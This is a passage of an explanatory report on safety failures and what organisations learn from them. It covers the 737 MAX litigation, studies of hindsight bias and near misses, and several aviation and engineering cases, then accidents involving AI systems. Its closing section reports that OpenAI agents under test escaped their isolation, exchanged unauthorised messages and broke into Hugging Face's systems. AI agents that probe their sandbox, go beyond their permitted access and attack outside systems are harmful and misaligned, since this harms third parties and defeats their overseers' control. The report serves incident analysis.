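The argument over the sensor matters more for blame than for the lesson about design, because in either case MCAS acted on a reading from one vane. If the NTSB is right about a bird strike, an ordinary event was enough to bring down the aircraft, since birds hit these sensors from time to time. If the Ethiopian bureau is right, Boeing had a manufacturing problem as well.

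### The 2020 law

The House passed the bill on 17 November 2020 with nearly 30 provisions (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure), and Congress enacted the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December as part of a spending law. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave, such as the four-second figure, before it delegates approval to the manufacturer.

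The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again after 20 months on the ground, in the same month as the House vote. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Boeing itself set up a new safety organisation, a board safety committee, and a more direct route for engineers to take concerns to top management.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but signed a deferred prosecution agreement under which it would not prosecute if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on training. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which the largest part was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families. The agreement stated that the misconduct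 was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, but these claims were not tested in a public trial of the company.

Only Forkner stood trial. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after less than two hours of deliberation. His lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he meant to deceive, so the verdict does not mean that the FAA was well informed. Boeing had admitted to fraud by an employee whom the jury then cleared, and the verdict gave prosecutors a reason to fear another jury trial.

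The families learned of the 2021 agreement only after the department had signed it. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that prosecutors had broken a law on victims' rights by not consulting them, but he reluctantly decided that he could offer no remedy. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, writes in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that an appeals court told the families in December 2023 that their challenge was premature. Three weeks later, two days before the agreement was due to expire, the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737-9.

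In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and proposed to withdraw the charge in return for a further $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks this down into a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for Boeing to spend on compliance, safety and quality.

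O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He had earlier said Boeing's offence might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", and he thought the new deal did not hold the company accountable enough to protect the public. But the law did not let him block a dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then face no further punishment.

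Thirty-one families asked the appeals court to revive the case, while Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 supported the settlement and dozens more did not oppose it (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). The court unanimously refused on 31 March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). In May it declined to rehear the matter, holding that it had no jurisdiction (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). In Cassell's view, the court had told the families in 2026 that they were too late, after telling them in 2023 that they were too early.

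AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reported that payments from the $444.5 million fund were due to begin in September 2026. Divided equally, the fund comes to about $1.28 million for each of the 346 people killed.

### Juries that decided only the amount

Most civil claims ended in confidential settlements, including the last claim over the Lion Air crash, which was settled in February 2026. Five cases reached a courtroom between November 2025 and August 2026.

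| Trial | Plaintiff | What the jury had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Widower of a passenger on flight 302 | Amount of damages | $28.45 million |
| January 2026 | Relatives of a crash victim | Nothing in the end | Settlement after the second day |
| May 2026 | Family of Samya Stumo, aged 24 | Amount of damages | $49.5 million |
| May 2026 | The Polish airline LOT, which claimed $250 million for lost income | Whether Boeing had misled the airline | Boeing not liable |
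| August 2026 | Widow of Michael Ryan, a UN engineer aged 39 | Amount of damages | $29 million |

Boeing did not contest its responsibility to the families. Its lawyer told the Stumo jury that the "only disagreement" was over the exact amount, according to TAG24's *Boeing 737 MAX victim's family awarded tens of millions in damages*. The jury took about two hours to decide. Three months later Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time (Finn (2026), *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). Her lawyer had said that she wanted accountability from a jury rather than money directly from Boeing (CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026)). After her trial only two suits over the Ethiopian crash remained open, according to Blick.

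LOT's case is the exception, because the airline had to prove that Boeing deceived it. Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the first MAX claim by an airline to reach trial. The verdict for Boeing supports the prosecutors' view that a jury might not convict. It does not contradict Boeing's admission to the Justice Department, which concerned what the FAA's training officials knew rather than what a customer relied on.

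### What a settlement keeps out of the record

When a company admits liability, most of the evidence about its conduct becomes irrelevant. If the only issue is how much a family has lost, a judge has little reason to let lawyers question executives about a simulator test. After the verdict, Stumo's mother, Nadia Milleron, complained that Boeing's acceptance of responsibility had spared it the scrutiny of a trial and kept her from learning who in the company was responsible (Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme*). She wanted to sue former chief executives and parts makers for punitive damages, which would make their conduct relevant again.

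Settlements before trial keep more from the public, because material the lawyers have already collected can stay under protective orders. In August 2026 subsidiaries of Norwegian Air asked a federal judge to order that a former Boeing executive be questioned. They argued that he had unique insight into what top leaders heard while Boeing was developing the MAX, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. If the airline settles, the public may never read his answers.

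In a Delaware suit, shareholders claimed that before the crashes Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no channel through which internal complaints could reach directors, and no regular discussion of safety. In 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, let the case proceed. She assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and the parties settled before a court decided whether they were. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation or safety experience and to appoint a safety ombudsman for five years.

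Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the same judge dismissed a similar suit over the 2024 panel blowout. It attributes the different outcomes to what the board was doing and recording before each event. Lawsuits can therefore push directors to keep better records, even when no court hears the evidence.

By settling, families get money sooner, avoid hearing the crash described in detail, and avoid the risk of ending up with nothing, which happened to LOT. It would be unfair to expect them to continue a lawsuit for the sake of the public record. But a confidential settlement benefits the two sides while withholding information from others who need it, such as the next airline to buy the aircraft.

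Settlements in the MAX cases kept less from the public than usual because Congress had already published so much. By contrast, General Motors settled with the Melton family in 2013, months before it recalled any cars for the ignition switch defect. Some questions about the MAX remain open, including what Forkner knew in March 2016 and why Boeing did not copy the KC-46's safer design. No court has tested how much senior executives understood between the two crashes.

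Relatives of the 179 people killed when a Jeju Air 737-800 crashed at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024 are now trying to get records of this kind from Boeing. The aircraft hit a concrete-backed embankment near the runway after a bird strike, and Korean investigators have concentrated on the embankment. The families want to know how the aircraft's systems responded to the birds, and they are suing Boeing in Seattle partly because American discovery could give them its failure analyses, bird-strike test results and files on similar accidents, according to The Korea Times' *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts* (2026). By September 2026 the suit covered 53 victims, and the families were preparing for Boeing to ask the judge to send the case to Korea.

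## Research on hindsight and near misses, 1975 to 2026

Investigators who read a company's files after an accident know which warnings mattered, which the people who received them did not. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts judgement, and their results help readers decide how far to trust a conclusion that the company knew of the danger. Other researchers have studied near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, to find out whether organisations can learn about a flaw before it kills someone.

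### How the ending changes the evidence

People who know how something turned out tend to overrate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that first isolated it. Students in Israel read accounts, about 150 words long, of events they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with a sentence added saying that one of the outcomes had happened. The added outcome was different for each group, so three of the four were false.

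Students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of victory on average, while those told that the British had won gave them 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff then asked new students to disregard the outcome, or to guess how students who had not been told it would answer, but neither request reduced the effect much.

| What Fischhoff asked of students who had read an ending | Comparisons in which they rated it likelier than students without one | Average rise in percentage points |
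|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probabilities | 24 of 24 | 10.8 |
| Answer as if they did not know the ending | 13 of 16 | 9.2 |
| Guess the answers of students who did not know it | 14 of 16 | 8.7 |

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The Gurkha account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this detail 4.28 if they read no ending, 5.78 if they read of a British victory, and 4.11 if they read of a Gurkha victory. Similarly, to an investigator searching e-mails after a sensor has failed, every old message about sensors looks significant. In his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor with showing how hindsight led people to blame the Navy's commander for missing signals buried in noise.

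If hindsight raises estimates by an average of 11 points, a 30 per cent risk would look like a 41 per cent one. That can make a reasonable gamble look careless, but it cannot account for warnings written before the accident. Roger Boisjoly wrote his O-ring warning six months before Challenger, and Takata's Bob Schubert listed the altered test reports years before the first recall. Hindsight is a bigger problem when the evidence is ambiguous, such as a foam test with no pass mark or a simulator session with two pilots.

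Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated psychology studies, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure, Pinto (2024), may be part of the same project as Seda's, because the titles are so similar. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many settings outside the laboratory, including courts and safety engineering. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible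 effect, but that helping them reconstruct what they could have seen at the time might.

Some of the shift may be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* summarises a 2023 experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which hindsight bias appeared alongside better estimates for new questions. An accident is evidence about the risk that preceded it. The second 737 MAX crash was about 40 times more probable if half of all crews would mishandle a false MCAS activation than if only one in 100 would, the rate the FAA had assumed. Anyone who became more pessimistic after the crash was reasoning correctly, but it would be a mistake to suppose that the FAA could have made the same inference in February, before the crash.

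### Judging a decision by its result

Even a judge who knows exactly what the decision-maker knew may judge a decision more harshly when the outcome is bad. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician recommended a bypass for a man of 55 with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

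The students rated 140 pairs of decisions that differed only in the result. They rated the decision with the good result higher in 44.3 per cent of pairs, the one with the bad result higher in 9.3 per cent, and the two equally in the rest. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey questioned afterwards said that results should not count, but all seven had let results affect their ratings.

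The original study had only 20 students, and each saw both versions of a case, so some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online and showed each of them only one ending, as jurors and readers of accident reports also see. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. It was still 0.64 among people who said that results should be irrelevant.

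Baron and Hershey accepted that a bad result can be a clue to information that the decision-maker had and the judge lacks, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. Outsiders who cannot see a company's files therefore have some justification for judging it by its accidents. That justification weakens once a committee has 600,000 pages of the company's records.

### Why a lucky escape reassures

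*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on how people respond to near misses, with NASA staff among the participants. In the first, participants assessed a fictional manager who had skipped a peer review and the investigation of a possible design fault on an uncrewed spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, and in another the fault destroyed the spacecraft. In the third the fault appeared, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the clean success.

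In the second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others, according to an article Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen wrote for *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. Both groups said they understood that the risk was 40 per cent.

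A clean record can be a good reason to feel safer. Suppose an engineer thinks a storm's chance of wrecking the rover is equally likely to be 40 per cent or 10 per cent. The chance of surviving three storms is 0.6³, or 0.216, in the first case and 0.9³, or 0.729, in the second. After three safe crossings, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50 per cent to 0.216/(0.216 + 0.729), about 23 per cent, and the engineer's overall estimate of the risk falls from 25 per cent to about 17. But the participants had accepted the 40 per cent figure, so the earlier storms should not have changed their decision. Engineers on real projects rarely know the true figure, so some of their reassurance is reasonable, which makes it harder to persuade them that the rest is not.

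People's response to a near miss also depends on how they describe it to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, defined near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and tested reactions to hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. An article from AIHA, an American association of workplace-health specialists, argues that most people see near misses as false alarms until an accident happens.

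### Learning from rockets and from surgeons

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined orbital launches around the world from 1957 to 2004. They modelled each launch's chance of failure using the earlier successes and failures of the launching organisation and of other organisations. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot what they learned from failures more slowly.

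Organisations can learn from failures without anyone dying, since most orbital launches carry no crew and an explosion may cost only money. An exploding rocket is hard to describe as a success, but the study counts a launch that barely worked as a success like any other. It therefore measures learning from visible failure and provides little evidence about near misses. Organisations that gave up after early failures also stop contributing data, which may make the survivors look like better learners than the industry as a whole.

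KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed 71 heart surgeons through about 6,500 operations with a new technique. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. The researchers suggested that people blame their own failures on bad luck or other outside causes. If so, the team responsible for a near miss may be the wrong people to interpret it.

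### Normalised, unforeseeable or concealed

Diane Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) expecting to find managers breaking rules under pressure. She found instead that each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers routinely reported a heightened risk, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. The accepted damage became the standard for judging the next flight, so the amount tolerated grew without anyone making a decision that looked reckless at the time.

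Despite the Challenger inquiry, NASA again came to treat a fault as normal, this time the loss of foam insulation from the shuttle's fuel tank. According to Engineers Ireland, engineers were concerned at first when debris hit the heat shield, but became more comfortable with every safe return. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven, because foam had punctured its left wing during launch. Investigators found that the tank had shed foam on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which they had pictures.

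In a 2011 article on a Boeing 737, the sociologist John Downer examined flaws that no feasible test would find. He defined an epistemic accident as one that happens because engineers held a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. The engineers' tests could not expose the mistake because the tests were based on the same belief. The 737, flown by Aloha Airlines, lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet in April 1988, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had expected any crack in the skin to turn at a reinforcing strap and open a small flap, which would let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks along one row of rivets joined up. Downer argues that such accidents are unavoidable in new technology, but that engineers can learn more from them than from the accidents Perrow described, in which small failures combine by chance.

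There were earlier signs at Aloha too. The NTSB blamed the airline's inspections, and found that the FAA had required checks on only some of the joints that Boeing had told airlines to inspect. A sceptic could say that accidents no longer look unforeseeable once someone reads the earlier records. Downer's defenders can reply that nobody had predicted that a 737 would lose its roof, and that the warnings look decisive mainly because the outcome is now known.

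Others believe that concealment is the main cause, since a company that admits a flaw has to pay for it. They can cite Takata's guilty plea and the admissions by GM and Boeing, which are stronger evidence than any sociologist's interpretation of meeting minutes. Successful concealment also leaves no case to study, so the known examples must understate how often it happens. But prosecutors, who focus on concealment, usually start investigating after people have died.

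In the best-documented cases, concealment better explains why a flaw stayed on the market than how it got there. Penalties for lying would have helped Takata's customers, though honest reports on new inflators would still have missed the effects of age. Such penalties would not have helped passengers on the Comet, because its designers believed the results of their own test.

### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

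Perrow's objection that investigators see only the systems that failed also applies to warnings inside a single company. If staff file 1,000 warnings and five precede accidents, each warning has a 0.5 per cent chance of preceding one, but investigators see only those five. Companies have no reason to publish the other 995, and investigators rarely have a reason to ask for them.

Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, cites a 2007 study of air traffic control in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The study examined 607 alerts that warned American controllers of two aircraft coming too close together. Controllers near airports did not respond to 44 per cent of them, and no errors followed. When controllers did act, it was usually before the alert sounded. The researchers estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of alerts were a nuisance.

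Warnings can be worth checking even when few of them prove real. If checking a warning costs C and a missed accident costs L, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is real exceeds C/L. With illustrative figures of $50,000 for an inspection and $1 billion for a crash, that threshold is one in 20,000. By this formula, a safety department should expect nearly all its checks to find nothing. But the formula leaves out attention. A controller who stopped to examine every alert would have less time for the aircraft in real danger.

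### 15,000 close approaches at Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The helicopter was following Route 4, which runs along the Potomac River and crosses the approach to one of the runways. Its crew should have stayed below 200 feet, but the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter near the river's eastern bank could pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet.

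After the crash, the NTSB searched records that the FAA already had. FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reports more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial aircraft from October 2021 to December 2024, or about one for every 62 airline take-offs and landings. The NTSB defined a near miss broadly, as aircraft coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

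None of the 85 encounters had ended in a collision. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a collision in up to 3.5 per cent of such encounters. They happened about 26 times a year, so the data could not rule out nearly one collision a year. The data could not establish that the risk was that high, but the record was much less reassuring than it must have seemed.

After an earlier incident in which a jet came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, the control tower formed a working group, which recommended moving or removing Route 4. The FAA did not do so, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The probable cause statement in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* blames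 the FAA for failing to review the available data and for failing to act on recommendations. Nobody had combined the fragments of evidence, and officials had also tolerated a known risk.

Homendy describes a process much like Vaughan's. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight. The NTSB concluded that years of relying on this had led to "a drift in operating practices" among controllers and helicopter crews. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he could see the jet, but nothing on the recorders indicated that the crew knew they were about to hit it. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact. The controller, who was handling up to 12 aircraft, questioned the helicopter crew after an alert sounded, but alerts had been audible during 18 of his transmissions in the previous half hour.

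The working group gave its advice before the collision and in response to a specific event, so the advice cannot be dismissed as hindsight. Still, the FAA's defenders can fairly say that visual separation had worked through hundreds of thousands of flights. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them, which would let future investigators compare the number of accidents with the number of close encounters.

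The NTSB has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry receivers showing pilots where nearby traffic is. A bill to require them fell one vote short in the House in February 2026, according to AM 590 The Answer's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026). In July, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy issued another statement about recommendations from the collision that were still open, according to the NTSB.

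### A broken bearing on the MD-11

On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo jet lost its left engine and the pylon that held it while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed 15 people, 12 on the ground. The aircraft was an MD-11, which McDonnell Douglas developed from the DC-10. Investigators found fatigue cracks in the metal lugs that joined the pylon to the wing, and a broken bearing in the same mount.

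In January 2026 the NTSB disclosed that Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, had written to airlines in 2011 about this part, which had failed four times on three other aircraft. Boeing recommended visual inspections but stated that a failure would not endanger a flight. Airlines did not have to follow the letter, and the more detailed inspection of the lugs was not due until an aircraft had made about 29,000 flights. The UPS aircraft had made 21,043.

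Boeing knew of the fault and judged it acceptable, perhaps partly because none of the four failures had caused a crash. Four is a very small sample. Even if each failure had a 50 per cent chance of bringing down an aircraft, there would be a 6 per cent chance that all four would be harmless. Boeing also had an engineering analysis, which may have been reasonable given the evidence available in 2011. It is unknown how many of Boeing's other letters about supposedly harmless faults have proved correct. In its January update, the NTSB did not give a probable cause or say whether the bearing had broken before the lugs.

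### Flaws that came to light without deaths

Boeing's 787 had been in service for just over a year when a battery caught fire on a parked Japan Airlines aircraft in Boston on 7 January 2013. Nine days later another battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the 787 that day and other regulators followed, although nobody had died. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the fleet had flown only about 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in that many hours would have been about one in 70,000.

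The FAA reacted faster to two battery failures on the 787 than to the 189 deaths on Lion Air flight 610. The 787 was easier to ground because only about 50 were in service and there was no pilot error or bad repair to blame instead. Investigators never established exactly why the battery cells short-circuited. Boeing could still contain a fire by insulating the cells from one another and enclosing the battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside, and the aircraft flew again in April.

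Luck limited the harm when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in January 2024. The two seats beside the hole were empty, and most passengers had their seat belts on because the aircraft was still climbing. The NTSB said the accident endangered all 177 people aboard. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the panel for a repair, and Boeing could find no record of the work. Ed Pierson's 2018 warning to the factory's managers had little to do with the two MAX crashes, but he was right about this kind of mistake.

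The Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, had a flaw that its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, discovered without an accident. In 1978, a year after the tower opened, he recalculated its strength after a student asked about the design. He found that winds striking it diagonally put much more force on its joints than he had allowed for, and that the builders had bolted the joints instead of welding them. He estimated that a storm that New York could expect about every 16 years might topple the tower if a power cut disabled the device that damped its swaying. He told the owner, and welders worked at night for weeks to reinforce the joints.

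LeMessurier could act quickly because he understood the calculation and had direct access to people who could pay for the repair. He and the owner kept the danger from the public. Officials planned an evacuation without telling the neighbourhood, and a newspaper strike helped keep the story quiet until *The New Yorker* published it in 1995. In 2019 engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology questioned whether diagonal winds were the worst case. Even if LeMessurier overestimated the danger, a 1 per cent chance of collapse would have been enough to justify the repair, which cost only a few million dollars.

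## Accidents and incidents with AI systems, 2018 to 2026

Software that drives a car or carries out a computing task can log each step. After an accident, investigators may learn more from this log than from an aircraft's flight recorder, which stores what the pilots did but not how they understood the situation. However, the log usually belongs to the company that built the system, and outsiders have needed legal powers, lawsuits or an invitation to read it.

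### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was behind the wheel as a safety operator. The NTSB obtained the software's log and published a timeline in its 2019 report. The car had a radar and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when the radar first detected her.

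| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Continued |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then unknown, changing several times | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | Began a one-second pause before any braking |
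| 0.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber included the one-second pause because earlier versions had braked hard for hazards that did not exist, and the pause gave the software or the operator time to check. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gently and sound an alert.

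A car travelling at 44 mph needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds. The software had therefore tracked an object for more than four seconds during which braking would have stopped the car in time. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, immediate hard braking would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 17 mph.

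The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking system whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

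Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, e-mailed senior colleagues to complain that cars were being damaged almost every other day and that some operators were badly trained. He recommended a much smaller fleet and a return to two operators in each car. *The Information* published the e-mail in December 2018. Miller had identified a weakness in the human supervision Uber relied on when its software failed, and a second operator might have been watching the road. He did not mention the pause or the changing classifications, so he had not predicted this particular failure.

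Uber's automated cars had not driven enough miles to show whether they were safe. The company had announced two million automated miles by December 2017. Even if no one had died in those miles, by the rule of three the true death rate could have been as high as 150 per 100 million miles, compared with a little over one for human driving in the United States.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

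### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car over, as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

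Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began briefing officials. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw that day ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned from another government agency that the taxi had moved again. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's permits to operate without drivers.

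Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the briefings. Cruise staff had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections seem to have disrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them.

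That explanation does not account for the written report. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Cruise's first report on this one left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The software flaw was probably unknown before the accident, but much of the company knew about it within hours. Officials who believed the taxi had simply stopped had no reason to keep Cruise's other taxis off the road.

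### The missing Tesla file

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign and a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

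After a serious collision, a Tesla normally sends the company a file of video and sensor data. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family asked for this file for years, and Tesla said it could not find one. Experts for the plaintiffs, with help from a hacker known online as greentheonly, eventually recovered data from a chip in the car's computer. The data indicated that the car had sent the file to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla later found the file on its servers. Tesla's lawyers called its handling of the data clumsy but denied that anyone had meant to hide it.

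The plaintiffs used the file to show the jury what Autopilot's cameras had detected as the car approached the junction. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set total compensation at $129 million and assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee, who had settled separately, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's share to about $243 million. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In February 2026 the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

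Tesla's decision about where drivers could use Autopilot belongs in the "known and judged acceptable" category. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers stop drivers from using such systems on roads they were not designed for, but Tesla continued to let drivers switch Autopilot on almost anywhere. Tesla reportedly turned down an offer to settle this case for $60 million. If it had accepted, the public would probably never have learned about the file.

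### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running code. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

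OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first of these messages to 12 May, during the training of new research models. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The people leading the repair either did not know about the messages or did not realise what they implied. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

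Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to the company's internal network. OpenAI's staff discovered the company's part in the attack on 20 July, when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI published its first statement the next day.

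Here too, people had separate pieces of evidence and did not combine them. The team that saw the messages in May had evidence of a new kind of behaviour, while the staff who dealt with the crash in July treated it as a security fault in one service. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent as training went on, and so had unauthorised messages between agents. But OpenAI had improved its search tools using what it learned from the incident, and the tools it had in May might not have found the same pattern. The increases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of what its staff should have noticed.

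### Anthropic's three organisations

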